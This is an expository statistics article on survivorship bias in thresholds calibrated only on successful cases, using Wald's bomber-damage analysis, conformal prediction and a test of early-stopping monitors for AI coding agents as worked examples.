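# Survivorship bias in thresholds calibrated only on successful cases

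## Cutoffs, outcomes and missing failures

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that passed some selection while overlooking those that did not. It can affect any choice of a cutoff, the level of a warning sign at which people will stop, pause or withhold something. For example, an investor may choose the loss at which to sell a fund, and an AI developer may choose the test result at which to hold back a model. Either may use past cases that ended well to set the cutoff.

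A cutoff based only on successful projects cannot show that a project beyond it will probably fail. Suppose a committee that funds construction projects wants to decide when to withdraw, based on how far over budget a project is at its halfway point. It looks only at past projects that succeeded. It treats the worst, which was 70 percent over budget, as an outlier and sets the cutoff at 40 percent, because 95 percent of the successful projects were below that. The committee concludes that a project above the cutoff is probably doomed, since successful projects rarely went that high. But it never checked the failed projects, and most of them may also have been below 40 percent at the halfway point.

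In this example, the overrun is the score, the measured quantity that the committee compares with its cutoff (or threshold). A higher score is always a worse sign here. Success-only calibration means choosing the cutoff using only the scores of cases that ended well.

Suppose the committee lets all 1,000 of its projects run to the end, applying the cutoff only on paper. It can then sort them by what the cutoff would have done and by how they turned out.

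| | Cutoff would stop | Cutoff would let continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds if left alone | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Fails if left alone | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The false-stop rate is the share of would-be successes that the cutoff stops, here 45 of 900, or 5 percent. Failure capture is the share of would-be failures that it stops, here 60 of 100, or 60 percent. The base rate is the share of all cases, recorded or not, that fail, here 10 percent. The committee fixed the top row of the table by placing the cutoff so that 5 percent of successes lay above it, but it had no information about the bottom row. The 60 and 40 in that row are made up, and 5 and 95 would fit the committee's files equally well (the proof is in the next section).

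A committee looking at a project that is 45 percent over budget probably wants to know how likely a project above the cutoff is to fail. In the table, 60 of the 105 projects above the cutoff fail, or 57 percent. That figure depends on the base rate, even if the false-stop rate and the failure capture stay the same. If only 1 project in 100 failed, the same cutoff applied to 10,000 projects would stop 60 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 successes, so only 11 percent of the stopped projects would have been failures.

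### Selection on the outcome

The committee's files show selection on the outcome, which means that a case enters the data, or stays in it, because of how it ended. Other kinds of selection can be harmless. An archive that kept only the projects begun in even-numbered years would probably still hold successes and failures in about the right proportions. Throwing away the file of every collapsed project would distort those proportions, and collecting more files in the same way would not correct them. This kind of selection can be unintentional, since a bankrupt builder may have no one left to answer a questionnaire.

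Statisticians distinguish two ways in which information can be missing. A censored case is one that they know exists but whose outcome they know only in part. Suppose somebody tests a hundred light bulbs for 2,000 hours and thirty are still burning at the end. Nobody knows how long those thirty will last, but it is useful to know that each lasted at least 2,000 hours. Truncated data lack some cases altogether, often an unknown number. Suppose somebody asks the owner of each restaurant on a street about the worst month the business ever had. Restaurants that closed after a worse month are no longer there, and the visitor cannot tell how many there were. A rough test for truncation is whether one can list every case, which is possible for the bulbs, even if some entries read "at least 2,000", but not for the restaurants.

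### What Wald estimated from returning aircraft

The usual illustration of survivorship bias is a problem about armour for bombers, and many versions of the story contain invented details. During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald worked in the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that solved problems for the American military. His work on aircraft damage survives in eight memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego wrote a guide to them in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1984.

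Wald took as given the number of planes that went into combat and the number of hits on each plane that came back. He therefore knew how many planes had not returned, but nobody could count the holes in them. These planes do not exactly fit the definition of censoring above, because their outcome is known, or that of truncation, because the data include how many there were.

His method is easiest to follow in one of his hypothetical examples. Of 400 planes, 320 return without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Twenty do not return. Wald's starting assumption, as the mathematician Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, points out, was that enemy fire accounts for every loss, which rules out engine trouble and empty tanks. All the planes that escaped without a hit are then among the 320, and the other 80 must have taken at least one. Let q be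 the chance that a plane survives a hit, and assume for now that earlier hits do not weaken it. If 32 planes came home with one hit, about 32/q planes must have been due to take one hit. By the same reasoning about 20/q² were due to take two, and so on. ("Due" matters, because a plane that falls at its first hit takes no more. Wald got round this by imagining that the enemy fired dummy bullets.) All these groups together must add up to 80:

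32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q = 0.85, so each hit has about a 15 percent chance of bringing down a plane. In this example, Wald could then estimate that about 12 of the 20 missing planes went down at the first hit and about 5 at the second.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that hits do not weaken a plane. When Wald relaxed it, he obtained ranges instead of single values. In another invented mission, he supposed that the chance of surviving each further hit was between 80 and 90 percent of the chance of surviving the hit before. The probability of a plane surviving one hit was then between 84 and 97 percent, and of surviving five hits between 9 and 15 percent. These ranges come entirely from the weaker assumption, because he treated the number of planes as unlimited. Small samples add a separate uncertainty. For a mission of 500 planes with 25 losses,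 under the original assumption, his 95 percent confidence limits for q were 0.80 and 0.91.

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the kind available would determine its value. In the 400-plane example, the chance of surviving a hit is identified only because of the added assumption. In *Gone with the Planes*, Fe (2022) interprets Wald's ranges as a forerunner of partial identification, the econometric practice of reporting bounds on a quantity when data and assumptions cannot determine its exact value.

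The most famous part of Wald's work concerns where a plane is most vulnerable, which he argued cannot be determined from returning planes alone. If a plane has two areas and every hit on the returning planes is in area 1, enemy fire may never reach area 2, or it may bring down every plane it hits there. Both explanations predict the same returning planes, so examining more of them would not show which is right. Wald needed outside knowledge of where hits fall on all planes, including those later lost. He proposed to get it from the dispersion of the guns, or by firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they struck.

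In the worked example, he assumed that each part of the plane receives hits in proportion to its area. Of 400 planes, 359 return, carrying 202 hits in total, and the overall chance of surviving a hit is again 0.85. To get the chance of surviving a hit to one part, he multiplied 0.85 by that part's share of the hits on returning planes and divided by its share of the area. For the engines, this is 0.85 × 19.3 / 26.9, or 0.61.

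| Part | Share of area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

The engines of the returning planes have fewer holes than expected for their size, and this shortage is the evidence that hits there are deadly. Without the column for area, the shortage would not be visible. Wald also considered the case where nobody knows where hits fall. One can still find the lowest possible chance that a plane survives a hit to a given part by assuming that no other part is vulnerable and that hits to this one caused all the losses.

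In the popular version, officers show Wald a chart of bullet holes and propose to armour the places with the most holes, and he tells them to armour the places with none. Casselman went through the sources and found almost no basis for this scene beyond the memoranda and two brief mentions of aircraft vulnerability in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, a member of the group. He softened this judgement in a postscript, because Wallis wrote in a later note that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes. The note supports the story's account of a disagreement, but no witness reported the dialogue. Casselman also writes that Wald gave no advice on what the military should do, which is slightly too strong, because Wald remarks in the last memorandum that results like his could serve as "guides for locating protective armor".

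The picture of a bomber covered in red dots that nearly always accompanies the story is modern. According to a caption in War History Online's *Statistician Abraham Wald’s Counterintuitive Insight Saved Lives*, the damage pattern is hypothetical, Wald's report had no illustrations, and the concept dates from 2005. Outlook India reports that the Royal Air Force added armour on Wald's advice and that losses then declined, but nothing in the memoranda supports this. The same article presents it as a finding that a cannon shell in the engine was the deadliest single hit. Wald did calculate that, at 53 percent, but from data he labelled hypothetical. There is better evidence that the method itself was used, because the publisher's note to Wald (1980) mentions its application to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

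Fe's summary of the lesson, that returning planes revealed little about vulnerability, holds only for the returning planes on their own. Wald learned a good deal from them once he added the number of losses and a distribution of hits that did not depend on which planes returned. The construction committee has neither kind of data. It does not know how many projects failed. Its nearest equivalent to the dummy bullets would be the overruns at the halfway point for every project it began, whatever the outcome, and it does not have those either.

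### Absent, ignored and interrupted cases

People use "survivorship bias" for several faults that need different treatment, and it is worth checking which of them a given cutoff suffers from.

Sometimes records of the failures exist but nobody used them. The committee may have halfway accounts for its collapsed projects but have left them out because it wanted to know what a healthy project looks like. It can correct this by counting how many of the failed projects exceeded 40 percent, which takes an afternoon and no statistical theory. This check is easy to overlook because a report that describes only the successes looks the same whether or not records of the failures exist.

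If the archive never included the failures, someone has to look for them elsewhere, such as in court records of insolvent builders or the books of a bank that lent to all of them. Even partial information may help. If the committee learns only that 100 projects failed, it has the base rate, but it still won't know how many of those projects its cutoff would have caught.

Cases that somebody stopped are different because they have no outcome to find. When the committee withdraws from a project at 45 percent over budget, nobody learns whether the project would have recovered. If the committee applies its cutoff to the 1,000 projects, it has 105 stopped projects and can no longer see how they divide into 45 and 60. These cases are censored, meaning the committee knows that each one exists and how it looked at the halfway point, but not how it would have ended.

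The cutoff's measured performance depends heavily on how the committee records the 105 cases it stopped. If it records them all as failures because they were over the limit, it treats the cutoff's decisions as evidence that the cutoff was right. Its records then show 855 successes, none of which it stopped, and 145 failures, of which it stopped 105. The false-stop rate appears to be zero and failure capture 72 percent, when the true figures are 5 and 60 percent.

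Leaving the stopped projects out of the records is no safer. Suppose the committee later updates its cutoff from its most recent successes, again setting it so that 95 percent of them fall below it. The new cutoff will be lower than the old one, because the committee stopped every project that was not under 40 percent at the halfway point, so all of these successes were under 40 percent. Of the 900 would-be successes in the next 1,000 similar projects, the old cutoff would have passed 855. The new one passes only 95 percent of those, or about 812. The committee still believes that it stops 5 percent of good projects, but it now stops almost 10 percent, and one more update of the same kind would raise that to about 14 percent. The committee cannot detect this from its files, however carefully it keeps them, and can measure it directly only by letting some projects continue past the cutoff.

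## What a cutoff fitted to successes guarantees

The construction committee set its cutoff so that 95 percent of its past successes lay below it. With a small adjustment, this procedure gives a guarantee about future successes that holds for any distribution of scores. The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past cases to limit how often a scoring rule will be wrong. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a version for detecting outliers that fits the committee's situation. The user has only "clean" cases, and a cutoff set from them limits false alarms.

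### The rank rule

Suppose the committee has the scores of n successes and is willing to stop a share a of good projects. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest, works out

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

The method ranks the scores of past successes from lowest to highest and uses the kth score as its cutoff, with k rounded up to a whole number. It then stops any new project with a higher score. For 99 successes and a = 5 percent, k is 95, so the cutoff is the 95th score and four of the old successes lie above it.

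If a new success is the same kind of project as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the cutoff only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5 in 100. In general, the probability is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is never more than a, and tied scores can only reduce it. With fewer than 19 successes and a limit of 5 percent, k is n + 1, one place beyond the last score, so the cutoff is infinite and the committee never stops anything. A limit of 1 percent needs at least 99 successes.

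Here, "the same kind of project" means that the old and new successes are exchangeable, so every order in which their scores could appear is equally likely. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that exchangeable cases have the same distribution but need not be independent. In one of their examples, two numbers are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, but they differ three times out of four. Knowing one number helps predict the other, yet swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For the committee, exchangeability would fail if steel had become more expensive since the old projects, or if it had begun to fund larger buildings. New successes would then probably run further over budget than old ones, and the cutoff would stop more than 5 percent of them.

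Randomly re-splitting the data, a common check, cannot detect this problem. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) discusses PASC, a method for setting cutoffs in language software. One test of PASC used 1,000 scores to choose a cutoff and 500 to check it. In that split, 90.6 percent of the checking scores fell below the cutoff, against a target of 95.0 percent. Across 200 random splits of the pooled 1,500 scores, the average was 95.0 percent. Random splitting makes the two groups exchangeable by construction, so a good result confirms the arithmetic but does not show whether the original groups were alike. Noonan does not claim to know what caused the gap.

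The guarantee also holds for any score, however poor, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates emphasise. If the committee gave each project a random number instead of measuring its overrun, the rank rule would still stop 5 percent of the successes on average, along with 5 percent of the failures. A false-stop rate that matches its target is therefore no evidence that the score can separate successes from failures.

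### How far one sample can be off

The 5 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 successes that the committee might have collected, but the committee has only one. If the cases are independent and no scores tie, the true false-stop rate of a single cutoff follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters n + 1 − k and k. For 99 successes, these are 5 and 95, and the true rate is between about 2 and 9 percent for the middle nine-tenths of samples. With 999 successes, the range narrows to 3.9 to 6.2 percent.

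Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases as a rule of thumb. With a target of 10 percent, that many cases usually gives a rate between 8 and 12 percent. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) uses the same target with 100 cases, and the results vary so much that the average guarantee is a poor predictor of how any one cutoff will perform.

This matters most to people who will use one dataset for a long time. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that buys a single expensive set of clean data. The average guarantee holds across many companies with different data, so it does not protect a company whose set is unlucky. The paper constructs stricter tests that hold for the user's own data with a confidence that the user chooses, and connects them to the older theory of tolerance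 regions, to which Wald contributed. If the committee used the 98th of its 99 scores as the cutoff instead of the 95th, it could be 96 percent confident of stopping no more than 5 percent of good projects. But a higher cutoff will usually catch fewer failures, and the committee cannot tell from its files how many fewer.

Related cases make the rate vary more. If five of the successful projects had the same builder, they may have run over budget for the same reason, and five such files hold less information than five files from different builders. For independent groups of m cases each, Noonan shows that in large samples the share of the population below the cutoff has a variance of about

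p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here p is the intended share below the cutoff, and ρ measures how strongly cases in the same group tend to fall on the same side of it. With five projects from each of twenty builders and ρ = 0.25, the factor in square brackets is 2, so the 100 projects determine the false-stop rate about as precisely as 50 independent ones would.

The correlation between the scores themselves can be a poor substitute for ρ. In an example of Noonan's, cases come in pairs with scores between 0 and 1. The two scores are equal in half of the pairs and mirror images, such as 0.95 and 0.05, in the other half. The scores are uncorrelated overall, but both members of a pair exceed a cutoff of 0.9 in 5 percent of pairs, against 1 percent if they were independent, so the variance is 44 percent larger. The loss also depends on where the cutoff lies. In a collection of news text, about 1,000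 sentences drawn as whole documents were equivalent to about 217 independent sentences for a cutoff at the median and 621 for a cutoff at the 95th percentile. Grouping can also invalidate the average guarantee, because a new project by a new builder is generally not exchangeable with a pool of projects by a few old ones.

### From false stops to the chance of failure

Everything so far concerns successes. In concluding that a project above the cutoff was probably doomed, the committee confused the probability of a high score among successes with the probability of success among high scores. Bayes' rule connects the two. If b is the base rate, c the failure capture and a the false-stop rate, then

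chance of failure above the cutoff = bc / (bc + (1 − b)a)

The committee's files provide only a, the share of successes above the cutoff. Being above the cutoff multiplies a project's odds of failure by c/a, where c is the share of failures above it. A cutoff that catches 60 percent of failures and 5 percent of successes raises the odds twelvefold. If it catches 5 percent of both, being above it doesn't change the odds. If c is smaller than a, the stopped projects are less likely to fail than average.

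Collecting more successes cannot determine c. The probability of obtaining a particular set of success scores depends only on the distribution of scores among successes. Changing the failures' scores, even from all below the cutoff to all above it, does not change the probability of any set of success files. No calculation on those files can therefore distinguish a failure capture of 100 percent from one of zero, so failure capture is not identified. A capture of 5 percent would have fitted the committee's files as well as the 60 percent in the table at the start. The same argument applies to the base rate if the committee does not know how many projects it began.

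If the committee learned the base rate of failure from another source, it could at least calculate the maximum chance that a project above the cutoff would fail. With a base rate of 10 percent and a false-stop rate of 5 percent, that maximum is 69 percent, reached when the cutoff catches every failure. At the same false-stop rate, if fewer than about 4.8 percent of all projects fail, most of the stopped projects would have succeeded, even if the cutoff caught every failure.

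If the committee had the failed projects' scores, it could apply the rank rule to them too. Angelopoulos and Bates describe calibrating separately within each class so that, for example, a medical classifier meets its error limit both for patients with cancer and for patients without it. This requires examples of both classes, so someone must have kept the failures, as in the test of AI coding agents in the next section.

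### Three worlds with the same successes

Suppose the scores of successes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The cutoff is 1.645, which 5 percent of successes exceed. Failures make up 10 percent of all cases. Their scores are also normal with standard deviation 1, but nobody knows their mean. The table gives the consequences for three possible means.

| Mean score of failures | Failure capture | Chance of failure if stopped | Chance of failure if allowed to continue | Scores at which failure is more likely than success |
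|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 67% | 1.0% | above 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 22% | 9.3% | above 4.64 |
| −1 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 10.4% | below −2.70 |

For instance, the 67 percent is 0.10 × 0.912 divided by (0.10 × 0.912 + 0.90 × 0.05). Even a million success records would have the same distribution in every row.

If failures average 3, the cutoff works well, and only about 1 percent of the cases that continue fail. But the 67 percent failure rate is an average over all stopped cases. A case exactly at the cutoff has a 15 percent chance of failing, and a case with a score of 3 has a 91 percent chance. So the committee could not justify stopping a project just above the cutoff by saying it would probably fail.

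If failures average 0.5, the cutoff stops about 58 of every 1,000 cases, and 45 of those would have succeeded. The cases that continue are hardly safer than they would be with no cutoff.

If failures average −1, the cutoff does harm. It stops 45 good cases in every 1,000 and catches less than one failure on average, because the real warning sign is a low score. This can happen in construction. A builder who hides unpaid bills reports a small overrun, and a stalled site spends very little, so both may look healthy at the halfway point.

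### When the successes are a selection too

The argument has assumed that the recorded successes are a fair sample of all successes. They may not be, for example if builders whose projects succeeded after large overruns are less willing to hand over their accounts. Suppose that a success with score s enters the files with probability r(s), and let F be the distribution of scores among all successes. The formula that Noonan gives for such selected data is

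share of recorded scores at or below t = ∫₋∞ᵗ r(s) dF(s) / E[r(S)]

Each score counts in proportion to its chance of entering the files. The denominator, the average of that chance over all successes, makes the shares add up to 1.

Noonan uses two populations to show what can go wrong. In one, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every case enters the files. In the other, high scores are more common, with a density of 1 + 0.9(2s − 1), which rises from 0.1 at the bottom to 1.9 at the top. But the probability that a case enters the files, r(s), is 0.1 divided by the density, so it falls from 100 percent at the bottom to about 5 percent at the top. The two effects cancel exactly, so the recorded scores in this population are also spread evenly between 0 and 1.

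A cutoff at 0.9 therefore has 90 percent of the recorded scores below it in either population. This is also the true share in the unfiltered population, but in the filtered one the true share is 81.9 percent. A committee that believed it was stopping 10 percent of good projects there would be stopping 18.1 percent. So even the false-stop rate, the one quantity that success-only calibration is supposed to control, can be identified only if the recorded successes are representative of all successes.

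The filter in this example is severe, since nine out of ten cases are missing. In a milder version with half missing, the gap is 4.5 points. Noonan uses the example to prove that the matter cannot be settled from the recorded scores, and does not claim that the error is usually this large or in this direction. A filter that mostly removed low scores would make the cutoff stop fewer good cases than intended. The committee that kept updating its cutoff from projects it had allowed to continue is a special case, in which r(s) is 1 below the old cutoff and 0 above it. If r(s) is known and never zero, reweighting can undo the filter.

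Files can also contain failures recorded as successes, such as a building that opened on time and later proved unsound. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that such contamination often makes outlier tests too cautious. In the normal example with failures averaging 3, if 5 percent of the supposed successes are really failures, the cutoff rises from 1.645 to about 2.26. It then stops only 1.2 percent of real successes but catches 77 percent of failures instead of 91. If the hidden failures score lower than successes, the cutoff falls and the false-stop rate rises.

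### When good cases are all there is

Fitting a cutoff to good cases alone may still be the best choice. A new type of machine may have no failures on record. In other cases, the recorded failures may be too few to show what failures usually look like, or so varied that the next one will look nothing like the last. Fraudsters change their methods, so a cutoff tuned to last year's fraud could miss this year's.

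Anomaly detection, the search for unusual cases, openly works this way. Bates and colleagues list medical diagnosis, fraud detection and the monitoring of engineering systems among its uses. They note that some researchers call the task one-class classification because the reference data contain no outliers. An engineer who reports that a monitor flags at most 5 percent of normal readings claims only what the rank rule provides. Flagging a case may also cause little trouble, as when a bank can phone the customer about a suspicious payment and find out whether it was fraud.

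Such a cutoff is useful only if failures exceed it more often than successes do, so that c is larger than a and stopped cases are riskier than average. In the example with a base rate of 10 percent, this assumption narrows the chance that a case above the cutoff will fail from 0–69 percent to 10–69 percent. It rules out failures averaging −1 but is consistent with averages of both 0.5 and 3. Estimating how many failures the cutoff catches therefore requires knowing or assuming how far their scores lie from those of successes. That information must come from outside the success data, for example from an engineer who knows that bearings heat up before they seize.

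Rarity among good cases cannot replace this knowledge. The committee could stop the projects with the highest overruns, the lowest, or those in a narrow band in the middle, and each rule could stop exactly 5 percent of successes. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many such rules exist for any given false-alarm rate. Which projects have the rarest scores depends on how the committee measures overruns. If the committee replaces each overrun with its percentile among past successes, the scores become evenly spread and none is rarer than any other, although the projects are the same.

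Le Lan and Dinh conclude that even perfect knowledge of how normal cases are distributed does not guarantee that a method will find the abnormal ones, and that its designers should state their assumptions about anomalies. They cite experiments in which models trained on one collection of images failed to recognise images from a quite different collection as outliers. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) similarly concludes that a model can learn to detect kinds of data absent from its training only if the distributions meet certain conditions, and that no theory of when this is possible can cover every distribution.

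New cases can supply some of the missing information before their outcomes are known. If failures average 3, about 136 of every 1,000 new cases exceed the cutoff, but ordinary successes could account for only about 50 of them, so at least 86 of the 136, or 63 percent, must be something else. If failures average −1, only about 45 cases exceed the cutoff, and there is no excess. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once, relies on this kind of comparison. Bates and colleagues prove that it can limit the expected share of normal cases among those it flags, using only normal reference data and the scores of a new batch. The procedure doesn't limit how many failures go unflagged, and unfamiliar kinds of success would produce the same excess as failures.

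## Stopping AI coding agents early: a test with the failures kept

A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task in steps, reading files, editing code and running tests. Many runs fail after using a lot of paid computing, so stopping them early could save money. Unlike the construction committee, researchers studying agents can let every run finish, work out which ones the cutoff would have stopped, and fill in both rows of the committee's table.

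Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *StopLoss*, using a cutoff they had chosen from successful runs alone. StopLoss is a small language model that scores the progress of a larger one. The agents were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, working on two benchmarks of real software problems, SWE-bench Verified and the more expensive SWE-bench Pro. A run succeeds if its final code passes the benchmark's tests.

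StopLoss produces a score after the agent's 5th step and every third step from then on. The score is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the run will fail, based on the step number and the agent's last three actions with their results. The main version averages five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that Liang and colleagues trained on excerpts from runs on 4,867 other tasks. They labelled every excerpt from a failed run "abort" and every excerpt from a successful run "continue" or "deliver".

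Unlike the committee, then, the monitor itself learned from failures, and only its cutoff is success-only.

### Choosing the cutoff

A single score at or above the cutoff ends the run, so Liang and colleagues represented each successful run by its highest score. Their GPT calibration set had 348 scores from 90 successful runs. If they had instead chosen a cutoff that 5 percent of all the scores exceeded, those 17 scores could have come from 17 different runs, in which case the cutoff would have stopped 19 percent of the successful runs.

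With one maximum per run, the procedure is close to the rank rule of the previous section. A 5 percent target allows four of the 90 GPT runs to be above the cutoff, so the cutoff goes just above the fifth-highest maximum. Claude had 76 successful runs, but two ended before the first check, so the target allows three of the remaining 74 to be above the cutoff. If new successes were exchangeable with the old ones, the expected false-stop rates would be 5/91 for GPT and 4/75 for Claude, or about 5.5 and 5.3 percent.

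Liang and colleagues describe the 5 percent as an empirical constraint, not a guarantee under changed conditions. The GPT runs came from a third benchmark, SWE-rebench, and the researchers had already used the same tasks to choose among versions of the monitor. The Claude runs came from Verified and Pro themselves, but from tasks they left out of the test.

### What the cutoff caught

In the test, each agent ran once on each of 425 Verified tasks and 213 Pro tasks. The table shows the main monitor's results, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

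| Benchmark and agent | Successes retained | Failures captured | Successes stopped | Failures stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | 5.0% | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | 43.5% | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 19.8% | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | −30.6% |

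With Claude on Verified, the cutoff met its target perfectly but caught none of the failing runs. Judged only on the successful runs, this would have looked like the best result in the table. The monitor may have missed the failures partly because it was trained only on GPT runs. Calibrating on Claude's successes moved the cutoff but could not change how the monitor ranked Claude's runs.

Liang and colleagues also gave the same excerpts to six larger general-purpose models, asked each for a probability of failure, and set a cutoff for each in the same way. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, let 99.1 percent of Claude Sonnet's successful runs on Verified continue and stopped none of the failures. It stopped about three runs, all of which would have succeeded, yet its false-stop rate was still well below 5 percent.

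On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, the main monitor stopped about 40 runs that would have solved their tasks and about 30 that would have failed. Failures made up 32 percent of all runs and 43 percent of the stopped ones, so a score above the cutoff multiplied the odds of failure by only 1.6. On Verified with the same agent, it multiplied them by about five, but that figure is based on just nine stopped runs.

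Two runs on Verified, where the GPT cutoff was 0.876, show how the mistakes arise. One scored 0.955 while the agent was struggling to recover a stuck terminal, but its code later passed the benchmark's tests. The other never scored above 0.550. Its agent reported that its own tests had passed and that it was ready to finish, but the code then failed the benchmark's tests.

### The same cutoff on another benchmark

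For GPT-5.6 Luna, Liang and colleagues used the same cutoff on both benchmarks. It stopped 1.0 percent of successful runs on Verified and 27.8 percent on Pro, against a target of 5 percent. The small calibration set probably doesn't explain these misses. If a cutoff is calibrated on 90 independent successes of the same kind as the new ones, the true share of successes it stops will be between about 2 and 10 percent nine times out of ten.

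The monitor ranked runs about equally well on Verified and Pro. Liang and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among excerpts at similar levels of spending, the AUC was 0.622 on Verified and 0.614 on Pro.

These results are compatible because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the false-stop rate depends on where they lie relative to a fixed cutoff. Suppose each successful run's highest score is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cutoff is 2.33, which 1 percent of successful runs exceed. If every run on a new benchmark, successful or failed, scores 1.74 higher, the AUC stays the same but the cutoff stops 27.8 percent of successful runs.

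Liang and colleagues suggest two causes. Successful runs may have received higher scores on Pro, and they were also longer, with a median of 16 steps against 13, which gave them more chances to cross the cutoff. At the median, the extra steps add only one check, making four instead of three. If every check had the same independent risk of a false stop, one more would raise a false-stop rate of 1.0 percent to only about 1.3 percent. Higher scores, or a minority of very long runs, probably account for most of the change.

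Other monitors had the same problem. The false-stop rates of two StopLoss versions built on other models rose from 1.0 and 2.3 percent on Verified to 25.7 and 16.0 percent on Pro. The rates for the three GPT judges rose from 8–11 percent to 13–21 percent. All of the cutoffs came from the same 90 runs, so those runs were probably a poor guide to successful runs on Pro.

The shift also helps explain why the main monitor caught 43.5 percent of failures on Pro but only 5.0 percent on Verified, even though it was no better at recognising failures on Pro. A cutoff set from successful Pro runs would probably have stopped fewer good runs, but it would also have caught fewer failures.

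Pooling the benchmarks does not fully solve this, because a limit on the average rate across a mix of tasks still allows a much higher rate on one kind of task. The Claude cutoff, which came from 51 successful Verified runs and 25 successful Pro runs, stopped 2 percent of successes overall (9 of 433), but none on Verified and 8.4 percent on Pro.

The Pro results also come from only three software projects: ansible, openlibrary and qutebrowser. Tasks from the same project can be alike, as buildings by the same builder can, so these 144 successes are weaker evidence than 144 from unrelated projects would be. Liang and colleagues therefore advise caution about their uncertainty ranges for Pro. They tested only Python tasks, so the size of the jump may not carry over to other kinds of software.

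### When stopping saves money

Liang and colleagues judge each cutoff by the cost per solved task. Let C be the cost of letting every run finish and S the number of successes, so that each success costs C/S. Suppose that stopping avoids a share g of the execution cost, that monitoring adds a cost of mC, and that the cutoff stops a share r of the successes. Total spending becomes C(1 − g + m), and S(1 − r) successes remain. Therefore

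new cost per success / old cost per success = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

This ratio is below 1 only if g > m + r, meaning that the execution saved exceeds the monitoring overhead plus the share of successes lost. Successful runs can provide an estimate of r, but g also depends on how many failures the cutoff catches and how early. Calibrating only on successes therefore cannot show whether stopping runs early will bring the ratio below 1.

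On Verified, the 425 GPT-5.6 Luna runs cost $28.44 in full and StopLoss cost $0.44, so m was about 1.5 percent. With r at 1.0 percent, stopping had to avoid more than 2.5 percent of the execution cost, and the published saving implies it avoided about 7 percent. As a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the same runs slightly better, but its checks cost $33.20, more than the runs. Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUC in the study, 0.747, on Claude's Verified runs. It avoided 16.0 percent of the execution cost but spent 44.9 percent on monitoring, and the cost per solved task rose by a third.

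The saving on Verified would disappear if the monitor cost about four times as much, and it depends on very few runs. Liang and colleagues examined all 499 Verified runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, including those they had left out of the main test, and found that the monitor had correctly stopped eight failures. Three of these accounted for two-thirds of the execution cost avoided by correct stops.

Cost per solved task can also make a damaging cutoff look good. On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, spending fell by about 45 percent while the number of solved tasks fell from 144 to 104. Each solved task became cheaper, but under this measure a lost solution counts only as much as the average cost of producing one. If a solution is worth v times that cost, the condition becomes g > m + vr. Here, stopping early is worthwhile only if v is below about 1.6. A user who values a working fix at twice its cost would have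 done better to let every run finish.

### What other methods control

Several other teams published early-stopping methods in 2026, and their terms can mislead. "Recall" is the share of a set of cases that a method treats correctly, but the set differs from paper to paper.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) use "recall" to mean the share of successful runs that are allowed to finish. Their target of 90 percent recall lets the method stop 10 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, and sets no minimum for how many failures it stops. They train simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations and check each run at up to six points. Overall recall depends on whether the checks stop the same successful runs, so limiting the losses at each check separately is not enough. If two checks each pass 98 percent of successes, together they pass 98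 percent when they stop the same runs but only 96 percent when they stop different ones.

For a given limit at each check, they first set the cutoff from successful runs alone, with a margin for sampling error. They then try 46,656 combinations of limits on a separate set of successful and failed runs, and choose the one that saves the most computing while keeping the overall survival rate of successful runs above the target. Finally, they can fix the whole procedure and test it once on new successes. Failures are used to train the probes and choose the limits, but the certificate from this final test is based on successes alone.

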